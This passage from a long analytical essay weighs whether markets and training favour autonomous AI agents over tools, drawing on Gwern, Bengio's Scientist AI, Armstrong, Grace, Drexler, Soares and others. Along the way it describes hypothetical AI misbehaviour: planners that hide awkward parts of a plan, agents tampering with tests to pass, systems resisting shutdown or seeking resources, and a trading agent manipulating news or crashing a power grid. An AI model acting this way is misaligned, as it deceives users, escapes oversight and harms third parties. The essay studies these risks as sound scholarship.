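There is less evidence from outside games. Hadfield and Koh cite one fact-checking experiment in which AI alone outperformed combinations of human and AI. Gwern's aviation example is weak. He notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and infers that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer. But accident records include the crashes that pilots caused and leave out the ones they prevented, so they give only one of the two terms in Zhong's ratio.

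### Paying people to watch

The third problem Gwern raises is staffing. He wrote that the US Air Force used drones so heavily that it struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and that there were signs the pressure of operations was leading overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them. He expected the Pentagon to move gradually towards fully autonomous drones, despite any promises to keep a human in the loop.

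In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as anticipating "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a human initiates them. Its drafters added that the speed of war and the progress of rivals may require complete autonomy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering a similar change, and that one said adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". In Ukraine, AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 November the officials setting up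 a US Autonomous Warfare Command set deadlines for starting initial operations by 1 October 2027.

Gwern was right that militaries would move toward autonomous weapons, although officials cite speed, rivals and jamming more than a shortage of pilots. They have not yet gone as far as he predicted. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The new command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons at scale, but a person can still aim an unmanned weapon. The doctrine's drafters also warned of "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

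Offices also have to pay for oversight. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort of working with agents into specifying the task, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces. In Liang's model each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a better agent saves hours but twice the work still takes twice the supervision. Liang concedes that this result is close to an assumption, and his arithmetic on reliability is more informative. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 36.6% of the time. For an 80% chance of a clean run between checks, someone has to check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, the interval is 223 steps. Supervision therefore costs most when the agent is least reliable, which is also when removing the supervisor is most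 dangerous. The staffing argument becomes persuasive only as agents improve, when there is less supervision to pay for.

### Wanting the thing done

Gwern's last economic point is that customers want to find a particular photograph, not a low error rate at sorting images. Economists call this derived demand, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*. For example, people have software compile price lists for gas grills because they want a grill. The researchers expect people to use an agent when it decides better than they would, or when it decides about as well, or even worse, but saves enough effort to make up for it. In the second situation, an agent can replace a careful person with a good tool without outperforming her.

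Delegation works only if the customer can say what she wants, which is hard for some purchases. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house with buying one. The seller wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about commuting, schools, light, layout, noise and much else, some of which she discovers only when she visits. The researchers expect the number of such considerations to predict where people adopt agents.

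The customer for an agent may also be the company that deploys it rather than the people who use it. Gwern mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that chose recommendations for their later effects. The new system's lead author called the result the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said that it could lead users "toward a different state". YouTube got an outcome it wanted, but not necessarily one that viewers would have asked for.

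### Does an agent contain a tool?

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Where action doesn't help, it can refrain, and where action helps, it can do better. In symbols, let $T$ be the set of ways a tool can behave, $A$ the set of ways an agent can behave, and $V$ a measure of performance. Since $T$ is part of $A$,

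$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

He requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it operate long enough for the gains from trying things out to outweigh the losses. Under those conditions the inequality is correct, so anyone who prefers a tool can't claim that being unable to act improves the tool's best possible answer.

But the inequality compares the best behaviour available to each kind of system, while a buyer gets whatever behaviour training produced. She also has to consider the price, how often the system fails, what it costs to check, and who pays for any damage it does. Several of these costs come with the power to act, even when the system doesn't use it. Software that holds a company's bank password is a risk on days when it makes no payments, so somebody has to protect the password and audit the account. Companies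 limit who may sign contracts for the same reason, although an employee with that authority can do everything a colleague without it can, since she is free not to sign.

Strict liability for an agent's acts would give its owner a reason to prefer a tool. But Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and an agent with a very general instruction may do many things its owner could not foresee or prevent. If courts excused the owner for those acts, she would have less reason to prefer a tool.

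### Would agents win every competition that matters?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has made a stronger claim than Gwern's. He argued that once people can build human-level agents, those agents will be able to win every important competition, whether for money, power or knowledge, against whatever teams of humans and tools exist at the time. He thought futures in which agents offer no advantage were incoherent, or at least very implausible.

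The claim that a human-level agent would outcompete a team of a person and a tool depends on what "human-level" means. If the agent can do everything the person does, including use the tools, then replacing the person loses no skill and gains speed. The claim is then nearly true by definition, and the remaining dispute is over when such agents will exist. If the agent only matches people on most tasks, a team could still win by having a person do the rest. Correspondence chess fits neither reading well. Chess programs passed human level long ago, yet teams of a person and a program seldom lose, and a program alone would presumably draw with them. The person's slowness doesn't hurt the team because the contest doesn't reward speed.

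One objection to both writers is that most software never became an agent. Spreadsheets and word processors still do nothing until somebody types, and no rival drove them out by acting unprompted. Automated trading programs do act, but on their owners' behalf, and the owners don't want them to have aims of their own, which might lose money or break the law. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that every tool will become an agent, but it tells us less about whether agents will replace the people who use the tools. For decades no software could do the human share of the work on a spreadsheet, so there was nothing to replace the user with. Once some software can, the spreadsheet may well remain a tool, with an agent using it.

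Bryan's objection concerns everyone else in the process. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, ranks five challenges in putting an agent to work, from easiest to hardest:

1. Explaining the task to the agent.
2. Making sure that it tries to do the task.
3. Working out whether it can still succeed once it is dealing with other people and other agents.
4. Getting it the information and help that it needs from them.
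5. Getting partners, suppliers, customers and regulators to permit what it does.

He regards the first two as technical and assumes, for argument's sake, that engineers solve them. The rest depend on people with interests of their own. A worker may hide how much a new component would improve productivity to avoid a higher target. An agent might negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any human could follow, but somebody has to sign it and perhaps answer for it. Bryan points out that one employee can try out a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a firm has to reorganise itself to get the most from an agent, so tools have a head start. He compares agents to the tractor, which needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics before it transformed agriculture.

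A firm controls only part of $h$ in Amdahl's terms. It can dismiss its own reviewers, but its agent still has to wait for the other side's lawyer, or for an online platform that, as Shahidi and colleagues warn, may admit only agents it approves of. Bryan thinks this will delay agents but not block them permanently, and he wants firms and governments to loosen the rules that cause the delay. If he is right, competition favours agents more slowly than Gwern's examples suggest. A trading firm avoids this delay because it can remove a human from its own process without asking its customers to change how they work.

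### Where autonomy should come first

If these forces decide whether firms use agents or tools, firms should hand work to agents earliest where delay is expensive, a machine can check the result, mistakes are easy to undo and nobody else has to agree. Liang sorts tasks by two of the relevant properties, novelty (how much of what the person wants the agent cannot guess) and whether software can check the output.

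| | Software can check the result | Only a person can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Bug fixes: the agent works alone | Standard reports: the agent writes, a person reviews |
| Novel | A new algorithm with tests: the agent retries, a person says what she wants | Frontier research or product strategy: a person specifies and judges |

*Research with AI Agents* (2026) also finds the greatest gains where checking can be automated, above all in programming, where the human's job moves from reading each line to deciding what counts as a pass. It leaves to human review the questions that combine information from several databases or clinical systems. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an extreme case. In five weeks, one researcher directed a small group of agents that produced a chain of software and a processor design, which was sent for manufacture.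 Proof-checking software checked the mathematics, and no human reviewed a proof. This is one project, reported by the people behind it, and the researcher still decided what the agents should prove and settled the design questions.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to gain ground first in markets where people already hire go-betweens, including high-stakes ones such as houses and jobs. This is consistent with the prediction about mistakes, despite the high stakes, if the task is split between agent and person. An agent can read every listing and arrange the viewings without doing anything the buyer can't reverse. Signing for the house is hard to reverse, so the mechanism implies that a person will keep that last step for a long time.

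Military planners are contemplating autonomous targeting, although targeting ought to be the last decision handed to agents, since a wrong strike is irreversible and no test suite can verify the choice of target. For ordinary software, the Pentagon still keeps a person involved. Its September 2026 guidance, as described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any change that affects security or safety. A software team can usually wait a day for a reviewer, but a drone that has lost contact with its operator can't wait for human approval.

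## Does acting in the world also make a system more intelligent?

Speed, cheaper staffing and delegation matter only when somebody wants a job done. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning and reasoning. If he is right, a laboratory with nothing to sell that wanted only the world's most accurate predictor would still have a reason to build an agent.

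If acting does make a system more intelligent, the economic-pressure reply concedes less. A proponent can give up the claim that intelligence means pursuing goals and still hold that the most efficient way to make a very intelligent system is to let it act. This is an empirical claim about how learning works, to be tested with evidence about training rather than sales. If it is true, a law that removed all the profit from selling agents would still leave laboratories with a reason to train them.

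### What counts as acting?

Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly, to include the choices a system makes while working out a single answer. Attention, the mechanism that today's language models rely on, gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Other networks spend more computing steps on hard cases, or write to an external memory and look things up in it later. These techniques improve results, but none of them is agency in the sense that matters for risk. A program that spends longer on the blurred half of an X-ray is still only reading the X-ray. If these choices count as actions, every modern language model is an agent, including one that only completes sentences, and the thesis that agents beat tools is reduced to the claim that tools with these techniques beat tools without them.

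Some choices concern training: which examples to learn from, how far to adjust the network after each error, how many layers it should have. Gwern's best mathematical case is active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that somebody will label for it. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is "safe" below some unknown threshold and "unsafe" above it, and a system has to locate the threshold to within $\varepsilon$. The number of labels it needs is roughly

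$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the examples come at random,} \qquad \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if it chooses them.}$$

A learner that can choose its own examples requests the label for 0.5 first, then the label for the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, it needs about ten labels instead of about a thousand.

This learner has a goal, since it picks each question for what the answer will teach it. But the goal is to reduce its own uncertainty, a person supplies the labels, and the learner can't move the threshold. The case is different if the learner can affect what it predicts. Gwern relays Bostrom's worry that a question-answering system could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world. Similarly, a program that is rewarded for forecasting a share price, and can also trade the share, could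 become more accurate by forecasting better or by trading to push the price toward its forecast.

Gwern also describes systems that design other networks and systems that fetch their own data, such as one that learned to query a search engine for the videos most useful for training a classifier. Both kinds optimize a score, and both have small effects outside the machine because they send requests or take up a company's computing capacity. The importance of those effects depends on what else the systems are permitted to do.

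Gwern's argument is strongest at the outermost level, which covers robots, games and experiments. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long sequence of fine adjustments. Four possible movements at each of ten steps give more than a million sequences. An agent that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again will learn to grip, but a system trained on the random data has no successful grips to learn from. Records of human work have a similar gap. Competent people avoid the worst mistakes, so the records contain few examples of what to do after one. Gwern points out that a tool may be safe in that it isn't an agent but still be dangerous, because it becomes stupid outside routine use.

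His best-known case is AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself, explored positions that weren't in its data from human games, and became superhuman. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use AlphaGo to support nearly the opposite conclusion. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, and a program that has the rules can generate as many practice games as it likes. They attribute the gain to this exact model of the world and the synthetic data it made possible.

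Both descriptions are accurate. AlphaGo did act, but only inside a computer, and the goal it learned applies only to a board game. It shows that pursuing an outcome, even one outside the real world, can teach a system things that imitation can't. It doesn't show what happens when the rules are unknown. Bengio and colleagues admit that approaches like theirs have generally done worse when the system also has to learn the model of the world.

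Experiments fall somewhere in between. A medical trial that adapts to its results can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern rightly counts this as action. But a predictor could work out which experiment would be most informative and leave somebody else to run it, which is how Bengio and colleagues propose to do science. This brings back the human delay, at least for experiments that need a person, and with it the economic argument.

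Gwern's claims are more careful than his title. He calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, a "terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He allows that agents are harder to build, may need more data and can cost much more to train, and claims only that they end up better. He treats all the levels as one subject because, he argues, no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings, and the more layers an algorithm can model and control, the more it can do. That seems right about capability, but the risk rises steeply only towards the outer levels.

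### Would a planner recommend becoming an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool would produce plans that turn it into an agent. Suppose somebody asks a planning system for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources she controls. One of those resources is the system itself, which is smart and perhaps able to improve itself. So for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the system gets smarter. The plan might do this less explicitly, by copying the software into an agent as a side effect or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

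One objection is that a planner that would do this is already an agent. Whether that is right depends on how the planner picks its answer, and Armstrong's post doesn't distinguish between two kinds of planner. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans and prints the best one, which may well be "make me an agent". The other kind, like the system in Yudkowsky's example of the patient, ranks its own words by their effect on the user. It would hide the awkward part of the plan if that made the user more likely to agree.

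Armstrong says that the system might be motivated to mislead people, depending on the preferences its makers gave it, and that it is motivated to become an agent "without a hint of agency". Neither planner fits that description, because the one that ranks plans has no motive, and the one that ranks its own words has a motive but also has agency, since it selects actions (here, sentences) because they lead to an outcome. The objection therefore defeats the argument as an explanation of how agency could arise in a system that has none.

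Armstrong argues that a tool asked for a plan can recommend creating an agent. One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" does nothing to prevent the tool from suggesting a plan that creates an agent. This is correct, but the user then has to decide whether to accept the plan, and she could ask only for plans that leave the system out. The recommendation is also good advice only if the agent would do better than she could with the tool's help. Armstrong's argument therefore assumes that agents have an advantage, and can't serve as separate evidence for it.

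### The forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on a human in every loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a model on static data with prediction as its only task. He calls the result an "intelligence forklift". On this view, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was a next-word predictor that took 99.9% of the computing, plus a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. Agents would likewise get most of their intelligence from a part that had never acted.

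Prediction alone did produce considerable capability. Gwern had thought the possibility of a tool containing a planner was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after training only to predict text. This supports Barak on capability, because nobody had rewarded GPT-3 for getting anything done. It is less reassuring about safety, because much of what people write describes someone pursuing a goal, and a system that predicts such text well can produce more of it.

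Since late 2024, laboratories have put much more into the adapter. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides an unusually clean comparison. The company's researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned by prediction, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The model's score on the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers gave it no worked examples of long reasoning, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to go back over its own steps. In Gwern's terms, it had learned to choose how much computation to use.

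DeepSeek later reported that this kind of training cost about $294,000 for R1, against nearly $6 million for the model it started from. The original predictor accounted for about 95% of the total cost, and it may already have had much of R1's ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by letting models attempt each problem many times. Models with reinforcement learning did better with one or a few attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the original predictors solved as many problems or more. Barak would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills reliable.

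Reliability matters more as tasks get longer, though, as Liang's arithmetic on 100-step tasks showed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks to train its "deep research" product, released in February 2025, to carry out long web searches. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, where an earlier reasoning model, o3-mini, had scored 13.0%. But deep research could look things up during the test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of web access.

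The evidence so far suggests that systems get most of their knowledge from static prediction, and that learning from reward makes a large difference to what they can reliably do with it. This gives reward a smaller role than Gwern claims, because training in each case began with a strong predictor, but a larger one than Barak's 99.9% suggests. xAI reported in July 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used over ten times as much computing as before.

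### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed to keep the gains from prediction and leave out even the goals that a system might pick up from human text. His "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The system weights each theory $\theta$ by how well it explains the data $D$ and by how short it is, where $L(\theta)$ is its length in bits, and then averages over the theories to get the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

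$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,2^{-L(\theta)}, \qquad P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D)$$

The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well, but the chance of serious harm is 1% under one and 61% under the other. An ordinary network may settle on the first theory and report 1%, while the Scientist AI should report the average, 31%.

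Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how this system is meant to avoid becoming an agent:

- **The data.** A preparatory step turns most text into records of who said what. If a document contains "Hello!", the system learns that a certain person said "Hello!". A plea to stay alive becomes a fact about the person who made it, to be explained like any other fact, and the system gets no practice in making such pleas itself.
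- **The training.** Developers never reward, rank or select versions of the predictor by the effects of its predictions after release. Even choosing between two saved versions by how well their forecasts turned out in use is against the rules. Later events can enter the dataset for a future training run as ordinary observations.
- **The actions.** Separate code, which people can inspect, does any acting. Before it acts or releases an answer, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the code withholds anything too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) has the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, with the predictor forecasting the likely consequences first.

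They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would bring about some serious harm despite the safety check:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same error, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise this a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but measure neither. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which are rare by chance, and that training does not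 favour them. The guarantee does not cover ordinary mistakes by an honest predictor or deliberate misuse.

This design only partly gives up the learning loop that Gwern thinks a powerful system needs. People can run the experiments that the predictor suggests and feed the results into the next version. People, code and predictor together then learn by acting, but the predictor gets no reward for what happens. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that learning how the world works should take far less data than learning to answer every question about it directly. If so, giving up part of the loop might not hurt the system much. Nobody knows, because nobody has trained such a system on a large scale.

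The 2025 proposal says that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper gives a list of requirements for the data step but no finished algorithm. In late November 2026, the research page of LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, showed no trained Scientist AI. It listed only the original proposal, a non-technical overview, and experiments in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity.

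LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing for training and evaluating core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported the governments' support in September; the figure is in Canadian dollars. That autumn, Bengio told CBS News in the interview *We're racing towards huge dangers* that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the Scientist AI is only an argument, though a serious one, that intelligence and agency can be separated in practice.

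### Use or training?

If Barak is right, restrictions on agents should apply mainly to their use. Laboratories could train predictors of any size, because the danger would come from adding the adapter and the permissions. But on DeepSeek's figures, the adapter was cheap compared with the predictor, so the rule would have to reach everyone who holds a copy of a strong predictor, including many who could never afford to train one.

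If Gwern is right about the outer levels, a rule on how models are used would come too late. A company would reward its model for completing long jobs because that made it more intelligent, and could then sell it as a tool that only answers questions. The customer might be getting Armstrong's deceptive planner, which has learned to pursue outcomes but can pursue them only through words. A restriction would have to apply to training, and it would make the model somewhat less capable.

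Such a rule need not ban reinforcement learning altogether. A better test, close to the one Bengio and colleagues use, is whether the reward depends on something the system can change. DeepSeek's model could not change the answers to its mathematics problems. A programming agent rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass by tampering with the tests or by writing code that passes them without solving the problem. Bengio compared this kind of training to rewarding drivers for arriving sooner and relying on speed detectors to restrain them. The drivers learn where the detectors are, and a really smart one might hack them. The test is usable, although a system could still learn to aim for high marks even when the answers are fixed.

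Bengio and colleagues would go further, because they think predicting human text can pass on human drives even without reward. On their view, a rule about training would also have to cover the data, and no developer could comply until somebody built the missing data step. Their approach would still need a rule about use because, as they acknowledge, somebody could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next and write a program to carry out the answers.

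## Do markets reward the kind of agency that the risk argument needs?

Whether they appeal to profit or to training, people who expect firms to build agents often go on to argue as follows:

1. Firms will build highly capable agents.
2. A highly capable agent will try to control whatever could affect its goal.
3. So firms will build systems that try to gain control.

This works only if "agent" means the same thing in lines 1 and 2. The evidence for line 1 is that customers want a holiday booked or a bug fixed without approving every step. A system that does the job and then stops is an agent in this commercial sense. Line 2 describes a system that would use any effective means to its goal, such as hiding the cancellation policy so that the customer can't change her mind. The definitional objection was that risk arguments assumed, without argument, that "intelligence" includes having goals.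 The economic-pressure reply was supposed to answer that objection, but it is open to the same complaint if it assumes that being an "agent" includes pursuing control.

### From a thermostat to a mining empire

Grace argued in 2022 that the goal-directedness that economic pressure favours may differ from the kind that makes a machine dangerous. The dangerous kind is clearest in a utility maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected score. For many ways of scoring outcomes, it would have a reason to control almost everything, because almost everything could help. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

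No real system is a utility maximiser, because always finding the best action would take an impossible amount of computing. Grace calls anything that pushes towards an outcome without being a maximiser a "pseudo-agent", and she includes human beings. She illustrates the range with thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, a better one uses a cleverer rule, and a better one still also controls the windows. Far along the spectrum, a system keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building "a vast mining empire". These systems differ in how widely they search for ways to keep the room warm. Grace thinks humans are similar enough to maximisers to be alarming, even if they are not very far along the spectrum.

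Weak pseudo-agents are less like maximisers than people are, but they still make some desirable result much more likely. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". A designer could choose the rules so that the robot reliably tidies the house. The robot would not work out that removing the family would keep the house tidier, and nothing in its design would push it to become more coherent. But it might not cope with an unfamiliar house. Customers will pay for some ability to handle surprises, so firms have a reason to build systems that are at least slightly closer to maximisers.

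Grace adds that a dangerous system needs long-term goals. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the game raising money to invest in playing better. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so she suspects that firms have limited reason to train systems that do. This is only partly reassuring, because a company's five-year plan leaves plenty of time to gather resources.

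### What would a customer pay for?

Grace accepts that goal-directedness has commercial value because it saves the customer from working out the steps. Grace also accepts that a system closer to a maximiser would do this better.

Grace's argument against strong maximisers starts from a premise held by the people who fear them, that a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal tends to produce very bad results. If so, a customer who can't specify exactly what she wants, and hardly anybody can, should expect smaller versions of the same trouble, such as a thermostat that spends her savings on insulation. So the more dangerous strong maximisers are, the worse they are as products, and buyers should prefer something that achieves much of what they want with tolerable side effects. Grace compares this with hiring, where employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance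 the company in ways nobody foresaw. One reader pointed out that some employers look for the second sort.

She also thinks an owner who can't verify how an agent will behave has to treat it as risky, even if it would behave perfectly. If the agent is only a little better than a person with good tools, the person may keep the job.

But buyers weigh only the harm they expect to suffer themselves. Grace concedes that the market will probably settle on more agency than is best for society, since some of the side effects will harm other people, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it. An example with invented numbers shows how both could be true.

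| How the agent works | Value to owner | Harm to owner | Harm to others | Owner's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before each step | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Finishes the task by familiar methods | 30 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| Searches for new methods | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Seeks resources and control | 45 | 40 | 200 | 5 | −195 |

The owner buys an agent that searches for new methods, although society would do better if she bought one that used familiar methods. She doesn't buy the agent that seeks control, because it would harm her too much.

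That last result depends on her knowing how much it would harm her. If she estimated the harm at 5 instead of 40, she would expect a net gain of 40 and buy it. Two AI safety researchers, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), challenge the argument on this point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They agree that people probably won't build systems that they know will lead to bad outcomes. But the harm might build up too slowly for anyone to notice, or safety methods might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. Grace's customers learn from small failures, which protects them only if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. Jenner and Treutlein think that trial and error will quite likely stop working too early, and they consider this one of the main points the two sides could usefully debate.

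### Selling results with limited aims

If buyers want results from a system that doesn't pursue open-ended goals, someone has to be able to supply one. Shah's system that plans a single day's work looks only that far ahead. He pointed out that the reinforcement learning of the time had a similar limit. Developers trained systems in episodes, so one should expect a system to pursue goals only until the end of an episode. To train a chief executive this way, they would have to let the system run a company from start to finish many times, in different ways, which would take far too long. He therefore doubted that ordinary methods would produce a long-term planner, though he said it wouldn't surprise him if somebody found another method.

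In a discussion under the same post, Shah described an assistant that helps its user with one project and switches when she takes up another. He thought it differed in kind from a system that pursued the first project for its own sake. Unlike the assistant, that system would have a reason to resist the switch. Because customers change their minds, the market ought to favour the assistant.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing a single general agent with "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or testing a design. One service develops new services, so the whole collection can learn to do anything a general agent could. Some services may be agents, as a self-driving car is, but none has to run everything.

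His commercial argument is that people value AI for driving cars, proving theorems or caring for patients, and judge it on quality, reliability and cost. Scientific curiosity and old ambitions will encourage people to build open-ended, self-directed agents, but military and economic competition do not in themselves require them. He also expects senior decision-makers to keep making strategic choices themselves. They could choose quickly among excellent options, so handing over the choice would gain them little and expose them to a growing risk.

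Drexler's safety argument uses the orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligent system can serve the goal of translating one sentence. Google's translation system has no aim beyond the sentence it is translating, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Drexler says that components trained hard for efficiency would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because gathering resources wastes effort in a small job and developers will train such behaviour out.

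A bounded task has to limit resources as well as subject matter. Drexler himself recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that a system could pursue the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Unlike "produce the best possible translation", the instruction "translate this sentence within a second on this computer" limits the time and hardware a system may use.

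Drexler tests the idea on curing cancer. Soares had warned that a superintelligence given this task might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler answers that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, choosing projects and treating patients. Laws and ethical rules already demand human oversight of the riskier ones, so a system that avoided the overseers would be doing the job badly. This is convincing for medicine, where the customer usually has to accept the overseers, but less so for a customer who would rather not have any. Drexler also admits that nobody yet understands when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent even though none of its parts was designed to.

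### When the job is hard

Jenner and Treutlein define goal-directedness by behaviour, so a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. On this definition, a weak pseudo-agent that drives a car from one town to another is goal-directed and need not be dangerous. But they argue that any system that reliably achieves an objective all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find a new route to it. They think most new routes to very difficult objectives include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect customers to keep asking for harder things. Preventing all disease is hard in itself, while winning an election gets harder once the other party also has a powerful advertising system.

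Jenner and Treutlein are right that achieving a hard objective requires a new approach, but that approach need not involve power over people. For example, a system can look for a cure by searching among molecules for a new drug. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that they are relying on intuition here and do not have a precise quantitative argument.

The election is a better example for them than the disease, because a contest has no point at which the job is done. Grace similarly notes elsewhere in her essay that extra performance does not hit diminishing returns as long as an opponent keeps competing. Trading, advertising, political campaigning and war all have this structure. In these markets, buyers would pay most for a system that never stops looking for an advantage, and Drexler's bounded tasks fit least well. A commenter on Grace's essay argued that a system told to accumulate money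 will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor.

Drexler agrees that such customers are a problem. He describes a system that has internet access and is rewarded for money flowing into certain accounts. If it had bet on a fall in share prices, it could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He thinks the possibility that people will build such agents raises particularly difficult problems.

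### When the job is long

Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the length of a task matters too. AI systems were then poor at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. He considered these to be more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only the observable behaviour of turning back towards a target whatever gets in the way. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

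He reasoned that long projects in a complicated world go wrong repeatedly, and a system that drifted off task at each setback would never finish one. Customers who pay for longer tasks are therefore paying for more persistence. He also claimed that the target the system persists in pursuing may differ from the one its developers trained it on, much as evolution selected humans for having descendants and they then invented birth control. He added that a system good at getting round obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

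Soares called the link between long tasks and persistence almost tautological, which makes it hard to dispute but also limits what it proves. Some readers replied that one could ask a language model for a way round each obstacle and connect its answers to software that acts. By his definition this system would want things, but only what the customer asked for, and only until she withdrew the request. A defender of Soares accepted that such a system would be very safe but said it would still count as wanting things, so control should be discussed afterwards. That order is reasonable, but the conclusion that firms will build systems that seek control depends on the later question. A reviewer of the post thought that a system could want to finish a project and want even more strongly to act with integrity. The reviewer added that, despite the economic pressure, people could keep humans in the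 loop and decline to build systems that carry out long projects alone.

Some evidence suggests that persistence and related skills matter for long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are precursors of reliable autonomous work, and describes simple tests of them. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for AI systems to fix. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and the correlations don't show that one skill produces the other, because better models tend to do better at most things. A test of adaptability also doesn't measure whether a system would go beyond its task to stay in operation.

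### One strong agent among many weak ones

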